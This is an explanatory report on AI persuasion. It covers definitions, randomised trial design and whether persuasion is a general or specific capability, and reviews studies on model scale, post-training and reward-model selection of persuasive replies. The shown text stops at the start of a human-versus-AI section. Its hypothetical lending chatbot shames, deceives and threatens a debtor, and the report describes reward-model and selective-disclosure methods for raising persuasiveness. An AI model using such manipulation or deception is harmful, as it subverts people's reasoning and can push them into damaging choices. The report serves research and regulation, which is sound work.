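# Is AI persuasion a general-purpose tool or a specific capability, and what follows for its regulation?

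## What AI persuasion is and how it is measured

AI persuasion occurs when communication from an artificial intelligence system changes people's beliefs, attitudes or actions. Today the system is usually a large language model, a program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text, and the communication is usually a typed conversation. Companies sell software that writes persuasive copy, social scientists run experiments on how well AI persuasion works, and legislators have begun to regulate it.

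The same AI model can be used to persuade people for very different purposes. One organisation might rent it to talk people out of a belief in a conspiracy theory, another to raise money for a charity, and a third to sell loans to people who cannot afford the repayments. The first two uses already exist. *Can AI persuade us?* (Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan) describes conversational AI as a means of reducing conspiracy beliefs, and in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked participants to give money to campaigning organisations. The third is close to a scenario in *Queering the Audits* (2026), where workshop participants worried that a chatbot funded by advertising would steer people who mention their debts towards predatory financial products.

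Hinds and colleagues call persuasion a dual-use capability, meaning that the same ability serves beneficial and harmful ends. Legislators could therefore regulate either the model or its uses. A rule on the model would bind a charity and a lender alike, while a rule on uses could restrict only the lender. The choice depends largely on whether the ability is "general", a word that people in this debate use in at least four senses.

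The provider is the company that develops a model, and the deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to a particular use. One firm can be both, as OpenAI is when it develops the models behind ChatGPT and pilots advertising inside it, which it began doing in January 2026. Post-training is the further training that shapes how a language model behaves after it has learned from bulk text. The lender in the example is a deployer, and may need only a paragraph of instructions to turn a general assistant into a salesman. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) examines a mild version of this, in which a deployer nudges a chat assistant towards sponsored products.

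### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful definitions of these terms for language models. It defines persuasion as influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person can, at least in theory, resist. This covers both manipulation and rational persuasion, which offers facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The paper acknowledges that this is a middle position between scholars who also count force and threats as persuasion and those who count only the giving of reasons. The broad, neutral sense is useful here because an experiment that records a change of mind does not by itself show what caused it.

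Take a man who is behind on his rent and asks the lender's chatbot about a loan.

- **Persuasion.** The chatbot sets the monthly payments and the total cost beside those of a credit union, and he chooses on the strength of the comparison. (This is persuasion of the rational sort.)
- **Manipulation.** He has mentioned a daughter. The chatbot keeps returning to how ashamed she will be of him if they lose the flat, until he signs to make the feeling stop. It has told him nothing false.
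- **Deception.** The chatbot tells him that the interest rate is fixed, when it will triple after six months.
- **Coercion.** The chatbot threatens to inform his employer of his arrears unless he signs.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses instead of giving reasons the person can inspect. El-Sayed and colleagues add that it does so in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making, and they treat deception, which instills false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. They don't count coercion as persuasion, because a coercive threat is meant to leave the person no real choice.

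The categories are easier to tell apart in definitions than in transcripts. In their example, a fitness coach cites good evidence for the benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about his body. The session as a whole is hard to label.

Writers also disagree about two elements of the definition, one of which is intent. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, count it as AI persuasion whenever an AI system changes what its users believe. They deliberately leave out intent, though they concede that persuasion between humans usually requires it. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose task was to check the conversational model LaMDA for discriminatory language, became convinced that it was sentient. Google had never meant the model to convince him of that. If persuasion requires intent, then nobody persuaded Lemoine, which seems odd given that he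 changed his mind because of what the model wrote.

Manipulation is a harder case because the word implies blame. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) try to preserve the notion of intent by defining it without reference to a mind. They say a system intends a behaviour if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They distinguish intent from incentive, which exists whenever a behaviour would have earned the system more reward in training. A system may have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it. They admit that checking for intent requires some access to what the system predicts and values, and that neither can be read directly from a language model.

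The question of whether manipulation requires intent matters outside philosophy, as a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) shows. An algorithm tests variations of a website and keeps whichever ones make people buy more. The resulting page is full of tricks that we would call manipulative if a human designer had picked them. One can deny that manipulation requires intent, deny that this is manipulation, or blame a designer who took too little care. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) likewise suggests looking for the missing intention in the designer, the product or the user, or else relying on the effects that someone could have foreseen.

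The other dispute is over whether manipulation must be hidden. In an influential definition, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe manipulation as influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Klenk rejects this in *(Online) Manipulation*, using the example of a guilt trip. A father who thinks New York is too dangerous tells his adult daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels her holiday. He does this openly, but most people would still call it manipulative.

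Klenk acknowledges that without hiddenness as a requirement, manipulation is harder to distinguish from coercion. If the daughter sees what her father is doing and goes along willingly, it is unclear what he has done wrong. If she goes along unwillingly, it is unclear why this should not be called coercion. He answers by defining manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator does not care whether the method shows the target any good reason to comply. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) is more practical, and treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that sometimes fails, with guilt trips as the standard counterexample.

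For machines, it seems wiser to define manipulation without requiring intention or covertness. The shamed borrower above may see what the chatbot is doing, and quite possibly nobody at the lender ever wrote the word "shame" in an instruction. El-Sayed and colleagues quote accounts of manipulation that mention intention and covertness, but their working definition for model outputs requires neither. It depends on what an output is likely to do to the reader and by what means, which an outsider can at least begin to judge from a transcript.

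### Capability, propensity, use and harm

Arguments about dangerous persuasion often slide between four different things.

Persuasive capability is how large an effect a model can produce when someone instructs it to persuade. Strictly, it is a property of the model and the instruction together, so any measured figure is a lower bound for the model, which might produce a larger effect with a better instruction.

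Propensity is how often a model uses persuasive or manipulative techniques in given conditions, whether or not they work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measures overall propensity as the share of a model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues. These include appeals to guilt and to fear, false promises, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. A second language model identifies the cues, and the team checked its judgements against several thousand labels from human annotators. The study tests the model under two sets of instructions. In one, the model is given a covert goal and told to use such cues. In the other, it is given a similar goal and told not to deceive, with no instruction to use the cues. Comparing the two conditions separates manipulation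 the model was told to use from manipulation it uses without being told to.

Use means who deploys the model, on whom and for what purpose. Laboratory tests of the model cannot show this, because it depends on the deployer.

Both Google DeepMind papers distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong done to someone by subverting their reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person. Honest persuasion can also cause outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone persuaded, with good reasons, to give a child a nutritious meal containing an ingredient the child is allergic to.

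In practice, a system can have some of these without the others. A chatbot might play on guilt in every reply and convince no one. It would have a high propensity to manipulate but low capability, and would cause process harm without outcome harm. A very capable model might never manipulate anyone until a lender tells it to. A model that uses good evidence to talk people out of a conspiracy theory may be as capable as the one that sells the lender's loans.

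### How a persuasion trial works

Of the four, researchers can measure capability most directly, and they do it with a randomised trial. In a hypothetical trial, researchers recruit 2,000 adults to test how well a model can change their views on a proposal that their city charge drivers to enter the centre.

1. Everyone marks their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns each person at random to one of two groups of 1,000.
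3. The first group talks for some minutes with a model that has instructions to argue for the charge. The second, the control group, talks with the same model about cooking.
4. Everyone marks the same scale again.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 44 | 55 | +11 |
| Control conversation | 44 | 46 | +2 |

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes:

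(55 − 44) − (46 − 44) = 9 percentage points.

(A point is one per cent of the length of a 0–100 scale, hence the name.) The control group is needed because people's answers can change for reasons unrelated to the argument, such as reconsidering when asked a second time or feeling agreeable after a pleasant chat. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody thought to measure, but chance still leaves some error. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 9-point estimate runs from about 7.2 to 10.8.

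The choice of control changes what the result measures. Hackenburg and colleagues have their control group talk with an AI about a neutral topic, as in the example. Akbulut and colleagues give theirs information cards to flip over, and the cards favour one side. If such cards had moved people by 5 points in the invented trial, the same model would have scored 6 instead of 9, because the comparison would show only what the conversation adds to reading the cards.

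Units cause similar confusion. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event, such as switching sides, between two groups. If 30 per cent switch after talking to the model and 20 per cent after reading the cards, the gap is 10 percentage points and the odds ratio is about 1.7. With figures of 12 and 2 per cent, the gap is still 10 points but the odds ratio is about 6.7. Readers comparing headline numbers across papers should check which measure each paper uses.

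Even a well-measured 9-point change is an average, and would be the same if everyone moved by 9 points or if a quarter of the group moved by 36 and the rest did not move. It does not show whether people crossed from opposition to support or strengthened a view they already held, which is why Akbulut and colleagues score those two outcomes separately. It also does not show whether the statements that persuaded people were true or invented. Researchers have to ask participants again later to find out whether the change lasts beyond the day.

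Choosing an answer on a survey scale is also different from acting on it. Burtell and Woodside borrow an old distinction from psychology between an opinion, the answer a person usually gives to a question, and an attitude, an inclination to approach or avoid something. Survey scales capture opinions more reliably than attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also record actions. Participants who say they are willing to sign a petition can go to a separate website and enter their name and email address, and only those who finish count as having signed.

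The audience is also unusual because participants are paid to sit through the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that this level of attention may be hard to reproduce elsewhere. A lender, for example, would first have to get people to open the chat.

Finally, no ethics board would let researchers persuade real debtors to take ruinous loans. Akbulut and colleagues, whose experiments cover finance and health as well as public policy, used fictitious investment funds and food supplements, and small bonus payments. Such trials can show how much the loan-selling model influences people and what tactics it uses, but investigators can only learn from its customers whether they end up worse off.

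## Four meanings of "general" and "specific"

Suppose the model in the congestion-charge trial really does move opinion by 9 points. A regulator would like to know whether it could also sell a loan, whether next year's larger model will do better without anyone trying to make it persuasive, and whether there is any way to keep the charity's fundraiser while getting rid of the loan salesman. People tend to answer all of this by saying that persuasion is, or isn't, a "general" ability. That can mean any of four things:

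- **Breadth.** A model has a persuasive effect on many subjects and for many ends.
- **Common factor.** The models that persuade best in one kind of task also persuade best in others, so that one score predicts the rest.
- **Origin.** Persuasive ability is a by-product of general ability, and developers get it without training for it.
- **Dual use.** The same ability serves both beneficial and harmful ends.

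Someone who calls persuasion "specific" may be denying any one of these while accepting the other three.

### Breadth

A persuasive effect clearly above zero on each of a wide set of subjects would be evidence for breadth. Researchers need to fix the set in advance, or draw it at random from a longer list, because a hand-picked set may leave out topics on which people are hard to persuade. Evidence against breadth would be a subject on which capable models repeatedly fail to persuade people, in trials large enough to detect a modest effect. With 50 people in each group instead of 1,000, the congestion-charge trial would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and a real effect of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

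Breadth doesn't require equal effects everywhere. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results comparing AI and human persuaders vary widely between studies, probably because so much depends on context. But a model could be more persuasive than human writers on health and less persuasive on politics, and still change minds on both.

The claim covers the purposes of persuasion as well as its subjects, and a distinction from the economics of technology helps to separate the two. Ding and Dafoe (2021) explain in *Engines of Power* that a screw has a wide range of use, because most industries need to fasten things together, but little variety of uses, because it only fastens. A computer has both. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) cites research on AI dialogue about politics, ethics, education and lifestyle, which is a fairly wide range of subjects.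 But if all of those studies measured only opinions, they would show little about whether AI can persuade people to donate, buy things or quit smoking.

### Common factor

Psychologists have studied a version of this question since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed the pattern to a single underlying ability, which he called *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that "general intelligence" in this tradition refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities there are. If everyone in a town could cook, sing and do sums, but the good cooks were no better than the bad ones at singing or sums, the town would have a broad range of abilities without a common factor.

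Language models show a strong common factor on benchmarks, the standard tests of abilities such as knowledge, mathematics and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks, although he warns that his samples are small. The figure for human test batteries is typically 40 to 60 per cent. The result also depends on the choice of tests and models. An earlier analysis reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which were only moderately correlated.

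Persuasion might not follow the same pattern. Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, each attempt three tasks: changing people's belief about a policy, getting them to sign a petition, and getting them to buy a product. The following scores are invented, and each is a persuasive effect in percentage points.

| Task | Case A: X | Case A: Y | Case A: Z | Case B: X | Case B: Y | Case B: Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
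| Policy belief | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Petition signing | 5 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Purchase | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Breadth holds in both cases, since every score is above zero. In case A, each petition score is 1.25 times the policy score and each purchase score is half of it, so the correlation between any two tasks is 1. In case B, every correlation is −0.5. For policy belief and petition signing, the models' distances from the average are (−4, 0, 4) and (5, −5, 0), which gives

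r = (−4 × 5 + 0 × −5 + 4 × 0) / √(32 × 50) = −20 / 40 = −0.5.

(This is as bad as it gets with three tasks. Their average correlation can't fall below −0.5, because three rankings cannot all be opposites of one another.)

Suppose a regulator tests models only on policy belief and flags any that score at least 10. The rule flags only Z in both cases.

In case A this works well, because Z is the strongest model at every task and the regulator can convert a limit on one task into a limit on another. Ten points on policy belief correspond to 12.5 on petitions and 5 on purchases. If the regulator preferred a limit of 10 points on petitions, it could lower the policy limit to 8, which would also catch Y.

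In case B the same rule flags Z, which is the worst of the three at selling. It misses Y, which is the best at selling, and X, whose 15 points on petitions are the largest effect in that half of the table. Averaging the tasks would not help much, because the averages for X, Y and Z (7.7, 6.3 and 8.0) don't show that each is the best at one task and the worst at another.

Real models are unlikely to match either case exactly. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests on the same fifteen models and found a mean rank correlation of only about 0.25. Their methods are also a good guide to what should count as evidence, because a raw correlation can mislead in several ways.

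Noise makes scores on two unreliable tests disagree even when the tests measure the same thing. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the tests' reliabilities, or roughly how consistent each test's results are when researchers repeat it. With reliabilities of 0.8 each, an observed correlation of 0.4 becomes 0.5. The correlation is also uncertain when researchers test only a few models. Three models are enough for an illustration but too few to count as evidence, and even with fifteen, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.27.

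Refusals cause a different problem, because Dementaviciute and colleagues score a refused attempt as zero. A low score can therefore mean that the model persuades badly or that it declined to try. In case B, Model X would score 4 on policy belief if it moved people by 12 points whenever it argued but refused two conversations in three. It would then be as able as Z, and anyone who got around the refusals would have a second model over the limit.

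A high correlation can also be misleading. If the sample includes a few small, old models, they will probably do badly on every task, which makes the tasks look related even if the strong models rank differently on each one. Krakauer raises this worry about benchmarks, where early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. So the best evidence for a common factor in persuasion would be high correlations among models of similar general ability, across tasks with different outcomes, after excluding refusals. (A common rule of thumb is that two measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.7 or higher.) Low correlations under the same conditions would be good evidence against a common factor, provided each test is reliable.

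### Origin

Stanford Law School's *The Power of Persuasion (“Captology”) in the Age of AI* (2023) gives a simple early version of the origin claim: the more computing power behind an application, the more persuasive its output is likely to be. It then raises the question of whether regulation should depend on computing power instead of purpose. Regulating by computing power would make sense only if the origin claim is at least roughly true.

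The claim predicts that models nobody has trained to persuade will become more persuasive as their general ability grows, and that two such models of equal general ability will persuade about equally well. It would count against the claim if training a model to persuade made it more persuasive without changing its scores on general tests, because some of the ability would then be a separate skill. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a similar check, in which models took a broad knowledge test after persuasion training to see whether their general abilities had suffered. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, report that training made a small model about as persuasive as much larger ones, though the audience was another language model.

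Both could be true to a degree, with general ability supplying part of the effect and targeted training adding to it.

Cases of unplanned influence support the origin claim less than they seem to. El-Sayed and colleagues note that chatbots can persuade without being designed to, and cite the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him to end his life. But the lack of a persuasive purpose doesn't show that the influence came from general ability. A companion chatbot trained to keep people talking may learn to influence them as a result, and this would still be a trained skill even if the developer didn't intend it.

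Persuasion can be general in origin but specific in the common-factor sense, or the reverse. The two senses are easy to confuse because general ability could be what makes persuasion scores correlate. But a firm might train a model on sales calls and find that it had also become better at petitions and vaccine advice, by similar amounts. Models given that training would then be ahead on every task, and the common factor would come from a deliberately trained skill. Persuasive ability could also be a pure by-product and still be uneven across tasks, because one developer's training text happened to contain more political debate and another's more advertising.

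### Dual use

To test whether AI persuasion is dual-use, researchers would change only the goal and keep the model and the method of persuasion the same. The results would support dual use if the model is about as effective for harmful goals as for good ones, and if safety training that weakens harmful persuasion also weakens the good kind. They would count against it if harmful persuasion depends on its own techniques, such as guilt, false urgency or invented facts, which a developer could remove without making honest persuasion less effective.

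Some evidence suggests that the same tools may work in opposite directions. Hinds and colleagues describe accounts linked to a China-based operation that used AI to write polarising posts for both sides of the political spectrum. This shows that the model would write for either side, but not that the posts changed anyone's mind.

Dual use and breadth are separate properties, and a system can have either without the other. A chatbot that could change people's minds for or against vaccination, but on no other subject, would be dual-use and very narrow. A model whose arguments worked only when the evidence supported them could persuade people on thousands of subjects and still be of little help to a fraudster.

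Ding and Dafoe use "dual use" in an older sense, for technologies with both commercial and military applications. They similarly note that all general-purpose technologies are dual-use, but many dual-use technologies are not general-purpose.

### General-purpose technologies

"General-purpose technology" is an economists' term for inventions, such as the steam engine and electricity, that end up changing how much of the economy works. It became popular after a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. (The European Union's rules use the similar phrase "general-purpose AI" in a legal sense of their own.)

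Ding and Dafoe list three characteristics on which economists largely agree. A general-purpose technology has great potential for continual improvement, it becomes pervasive, and it has strong complementarities, meaning that much of the benefit comes from other technologies changing in response. For example, factories gained very little energy efficiency by just swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The main gains came later, when they replaced the central drive shaft with a separate motor for each machine.

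Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, give a longer list of six characteristics, one of which is having no close substitutes. This rules out the felt-tip pen, which people use everywhere but could easily replace. Their definition includes both technologies with many uses, such as electricity, and technologies with a single use that spreads across the economy, such as the printing press.

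*GPTs are GPTs* (2023) argued that language models are general-purpose technologies (GPTs). *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models, objected that they are not a single recognisable technology and that most economic activities made little use of them. The objection about usage now looks weak, and *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that AI now meets all three of the usual criteria. Bresnahan (2024) was more cautious in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*. He described the early commercial applications of AI as narrow but extremely profitable, and thought that spreading the technology across many sectors would take further innovations. On that reasoning, large profits from AI salesmen would not show that AI persuasion is general-purpose.

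Even if language models qualify as a general-purpose technology, persuasion doesn't necessarily qualify, because an application of a general-purpose technology may not be one itself. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, but the light bulb isn't one. *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, a Brookings working paper, uses the bulb as its example of an invention that raises productivity growth only until the market is saturated.

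So persuasion would have to qualify on its own merits. It does fairly well on pervasiveness. El-Sayed and colleagues point to widespread demand for persuasive techniques in educational coaching, weight management and skill development. Advertising and politics are other obvious markets.

The difficulty with calling AI persuasion a general-purpose technology is that it has substitutes. Bekar and colleagues suggest imagining a world without electricity and counting the technologies that would disappear. If every language model lost its power to persuade overnight but could still write code and summarise documents, campaigns would go back to canvassers and shops to sales staff. They would pay more and reach fewer people, but it is hard to think of many products that would vanish.

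A reasonable reply is that Bekar and colleagues count the three-masted sailing ship as a general-purpose technology, even though much of what it enabled was technically possible without it, because doing those things any other way would have been hopelessly uneconomic. Private conversations with every voter in a country may likewise have been possible but uneconomic before AI. But the ship also led to a long run of further innovations, from marine insurance to joint-stock companies, and AI persuasion has yet to produce anything comparable.

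The economists' label is a poor guide to risk. Bekar and colleagues count lasers as a general-purpose technology, although lasers fitted into the economy without much disruption. To know whether one test can stand in for many, a regulator has to look at correlations between tests, which are not part of the economists' definition.

### Knives, printing presses, hacking and pathogens

People who argue about AI persuasion often compare it to more familiar things. The table gives a rough judgement of how four common comparisons fare on each claim.

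| Comparison | Breadth | Common factor | By-product of general ability | Dual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Printing press | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyber skills | Yes, within computing | Unclear | Largely | Yes |
| Knowledge of pathogens | No | Unclear | Partly | Yes |

All four are dual-use, so none of them can settle an argument about any of the other claims.

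People usually use the knife analogy to argue that the law should punish stabbings and leave knife makers alone. It illustrates dual use well enough. It illustrates a common factor less well, since sharpness helps with most cutting but the best bread knife makes a terrible scalpel. It also misses the important difference that a person directs every movement of a knife, while a chatbot composes its own sentences in each conversation, and the deployer may never read them.

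A good printing press prints hymn books and libels equally well, so its quality is a common factor across different uses. But the press affects how many people a text reaches, not how convincing the text is. Hinds and colleagues suspect that the main risk of AI persuasion may lie in scale, speed and coordination rather than in how persuasive individual messages are. If they are right, the printing press is a better comparison than it first appears, and a trial of persuasive effect measures the less important part of the problem.

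Cyber skills are probably the closest match to persuasion in origin. Finding a flaw in a program draws on ordinary programming ability, and much of the work is the same whether the aim is to fix the flaw or exploit it. Whether skill at attacking websites predicts skill at attacking phones is an empirical question, like the one about petitions and purchases. Cyber skills differ from persuasion in measurement and defence. A break-in either works or fails, and other researchers can test it on an identical machine, while a persuasive effect depends on who is in the sample. A software company can also often patch a known flaw for all its customers, which nobody can do for a weakness in human reasoning.

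Knowledge of pathogens is specific in the sense that it concerns one subject, though it is also dual-use, since vaccine researchers need much of it. A developer can try leaving the relevant papers out of the training text and should still end up with a model that can write software and discuss history. Persuasive writing, by contrast, appears throughout newspapers, novels, court judgments and online forums, and a developer could hardly filter it all out and still have a useful language model. At least some persuasive ability therefore probably comes with general training, although targeted post-training could still account for a large part of its strength.

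## Where the persuasive ability comes from

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of a model's persuasive effect comes from its size and how much from what people do with it after its basic training. In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models argued for one of 707 political positions. The design was much like the congestion-charge example, and the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. This report calls it the Levers study because Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also led the petition experiment and a later contest between AI and human experts.

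### Computing power

The simplest explanation attributes a model's persuasiveness to the computing power used in pre-training. Commercial models are a poor test of this because each company then adds its own post-training and keeps the details secret. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore took ten open models, which anyone can download and modify, and gave them all the same further training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The models ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

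When post-training was the same, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points to the persuasive effect, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.42 to 2.25. The largest model used about 5,000 times as much computing power as the smallest, so the trend implies a gap of nearly 7 points between them. Nobody had trained these models to persuade, so this is good evidence that persuasive ability comes with general training.

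The effect of size is less clear for commercial models. Across all 17 models in this analysis, the gain was 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computing power. Among those with their developers' own post-training, it was 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval is too wide to show whether size matters for these models, since its upper end is as steep as the trend among the open ones. But size alone doesn't determine how persuasive a model is. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used an estimated 12 times as much computing power as OpenAI's GPT-4o. It moved people by 9.05 points, while the more persuasive of two versions of GPT-4o moved them by 11.76.

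### Two versions of GPT-4o

The other version of GPT-4o managed only 8.62 points. It dates from August 2024 and the more persuasive one from March 2025, and as far as outsiders can tell they are the same size and differ only in post-training. The gap between them is 3.14 points. Dividing it by 1.59, the gain per tenfold increase, shows how much extra computing power would have the same effect:

3.14 / 1.59 ≈ 1.97, and 10^1.97 ≈ 94.

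Less than eight months of changes to post-training increased persuasion by about as much as the trend predicts from 100 times more computing power, which is 3.19 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues directly compared the people who had talked to each version, the difference was 3.50 points, equivalent to about 160 times more computing power.

Neither multiple is precise, because the trend is uncertain. At the two ends of its interval, a gap of 3.14 points corresponds to anything from 30 to 860 times more computing power. The prediction also extends the line well beyond the largest models in the study. Even so, the result is a serious problem for judging persuasiveness by computing power alone, and some laws use computing power to decide which models to regulate.

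The difference in persuasiveness between the two versions of OpenAI's model is weaker evidence that persuasion is a separate skill. OpenAI may not have been aiming for persuasiveness, and the update could have made the model better at many things, including persuasion. Two models with equal computing power can still differ in general ability. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the two versions on general tests as well as on how much they change people's opinions.

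### Training a model to persuade

Deliberate persuasion training is a cleaner test, because the researchers know what they changed. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods.

The first method was to imitate successful persuaders. For each conversation in their first experiment, the researchers predicted the participant's final opinion from the starting opinion, the issue and personal details such as age and politics. They then picked out the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction, leaving out those with the weakest models, and trained open models to write like the persuader in those conversations. This added 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

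The second method used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies.

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations for which they knew how far the participant had moved.
2. They cut each conversation off after every turn, so that a conversation of five turns became five training examples.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read an unfinished conversation and predict how far the person would have moved by the end. It also practised side tasks, such as predicting the person's next message, which helped to stop it memorising the examples.
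4. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies whenever it was its turn.
5. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This added an average of 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two open models, which started at 7.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the smaller one, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The trend among open models predicts a similar gain from switching to the 405-billion-parameter Llama, which took about 50 times as much computing power.

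This result meets the criterion given earlier for a separate skill. The reward model only chose between replies, so the small model was unchanged and would get the same scores on any general test. But the small model could already write every reply that participants saw, so the method may have drawn out an ability it already had.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with modest resources could build highly persuasive systems this way. However, the scorer was a retrained GPT-4o, so the complete system was far from small. Anyone copying it would need to rent a large model for scoring or show that a small one scores well enough. They would also need tens of thousands of conversations with a record of how much each person's opinion changed. The AI Security Institute withholds most transcripts from its later contest with human experts, partly because they could be used to train persuasion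 models.

On commercial models, the reward model added only 0.63 points to a starting effect of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. The companies' own post-training may also have captured some of the gain already.

Reinforcement learning changes the persuading model itself. The model generates many arguments, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Cheng and You trained their small, 3-billion-parameter model this way. Their audience consisted of language models, and the 45 people they recruited only read transcripts and judged whether the audience's views had shifted by a reasonable amount.

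Their approach draws on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about influencing a rational person purely by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose that 30 per cent of a lender's loans would be good for the customer, and that customers sign only if they think the chance is at least 50 per cent. Without advice, nobody signs. With a chatbot that recommends only the good loans, 30 per cent of customers sign. Now suppose the chatbot recommends every good loan and three in seven of the bad ones:

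30 + (3/7 × 70) = 60 per cent.

Half of the loans the chatbot recommends are good, so a customer who knows exactly how it works should still sign. The lender has doubled its sales by giving information selectively.

Cheng and You based the model's reward on the audience's final position on a seven-point scale of agreement. Over three rounds of argument, training raised the average shift from 0.21 to 0.38 points. That is close to the 0.44 points for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but well below the 1.27 points for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that they had not trained to persuade. With a single message, the trained model still had almost no effect.

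The choice of audience mattered more than the training. Before any training, the small model moved a Mistral model by 1.34 points, over six times as far as it moved the Llama model in the main experiment. Training made it more persuasive to both models, and slightly more persuasive to a third. It therefore probably didn't just learn to exploit one model's quirks, but it may have learned something that works on language models and not on people.

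### Information and accuracy

A deployer can also make a model more persuasive without any training, by giving it better instructions. In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight instructions. The plainest, which told the model to be as persuasive as it could, produced an effect of 8.34 points, while one that told it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.60. That 2.26-point difference is larger than the predicted gain from ten times more computing power, though the instruction is only a few sentences long.

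Instructions based on more psychological techniques did worse. Moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values, was less persuasive than the plain instruction. So was deep canvassing, which means drawing out people's views before arguing with them. (These techniques might still work for human persuaders, especially if people see AI as less empathetic.)

Personal information helped surprisingly little. In some conditions the model, or the reward model choosing its replies, had access to the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and sometimes also their age, education and politics. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points across the three methods the researchers tried, and no method added more than 1 point.

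Both findings suggest that the models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues measured this by counting fact-checkable claims (claim density). Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

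Many of the extra claims were wrong. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 per cent of the time under the information instruction and 78 per cent under the others. The table shows what happened to persuasion and accuracy after four other changes.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
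| Imitation training, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Instruction to invent facts, compared with the ordinary information instruction | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The last two rows suggest that inaccuracy is a side effect of persuasion rather than a cause of it. Telling a model to make things up made it no more persuasive, and imitation training made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. One plausible explanation for the overall pattern is that a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of ones it can state accurately.

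Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive choices of model, instruction, personalisation and training would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition in their experiments. But it would make 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them would be inaccurate, up from 16 per cent.

### The contest with human experts

If the amount of information matters so much, AI should beat even very skilled human persuaders, who cannot type nearly as fast. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, since revised) tested this. Three of its four studies measured opinions on ten British policy questions, and the fourth measured donations. The AI persuaders were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, given the information instruction but no additional training.

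Five groups of humans competed against them, for prizes of up to £1,000 in every group except the first.

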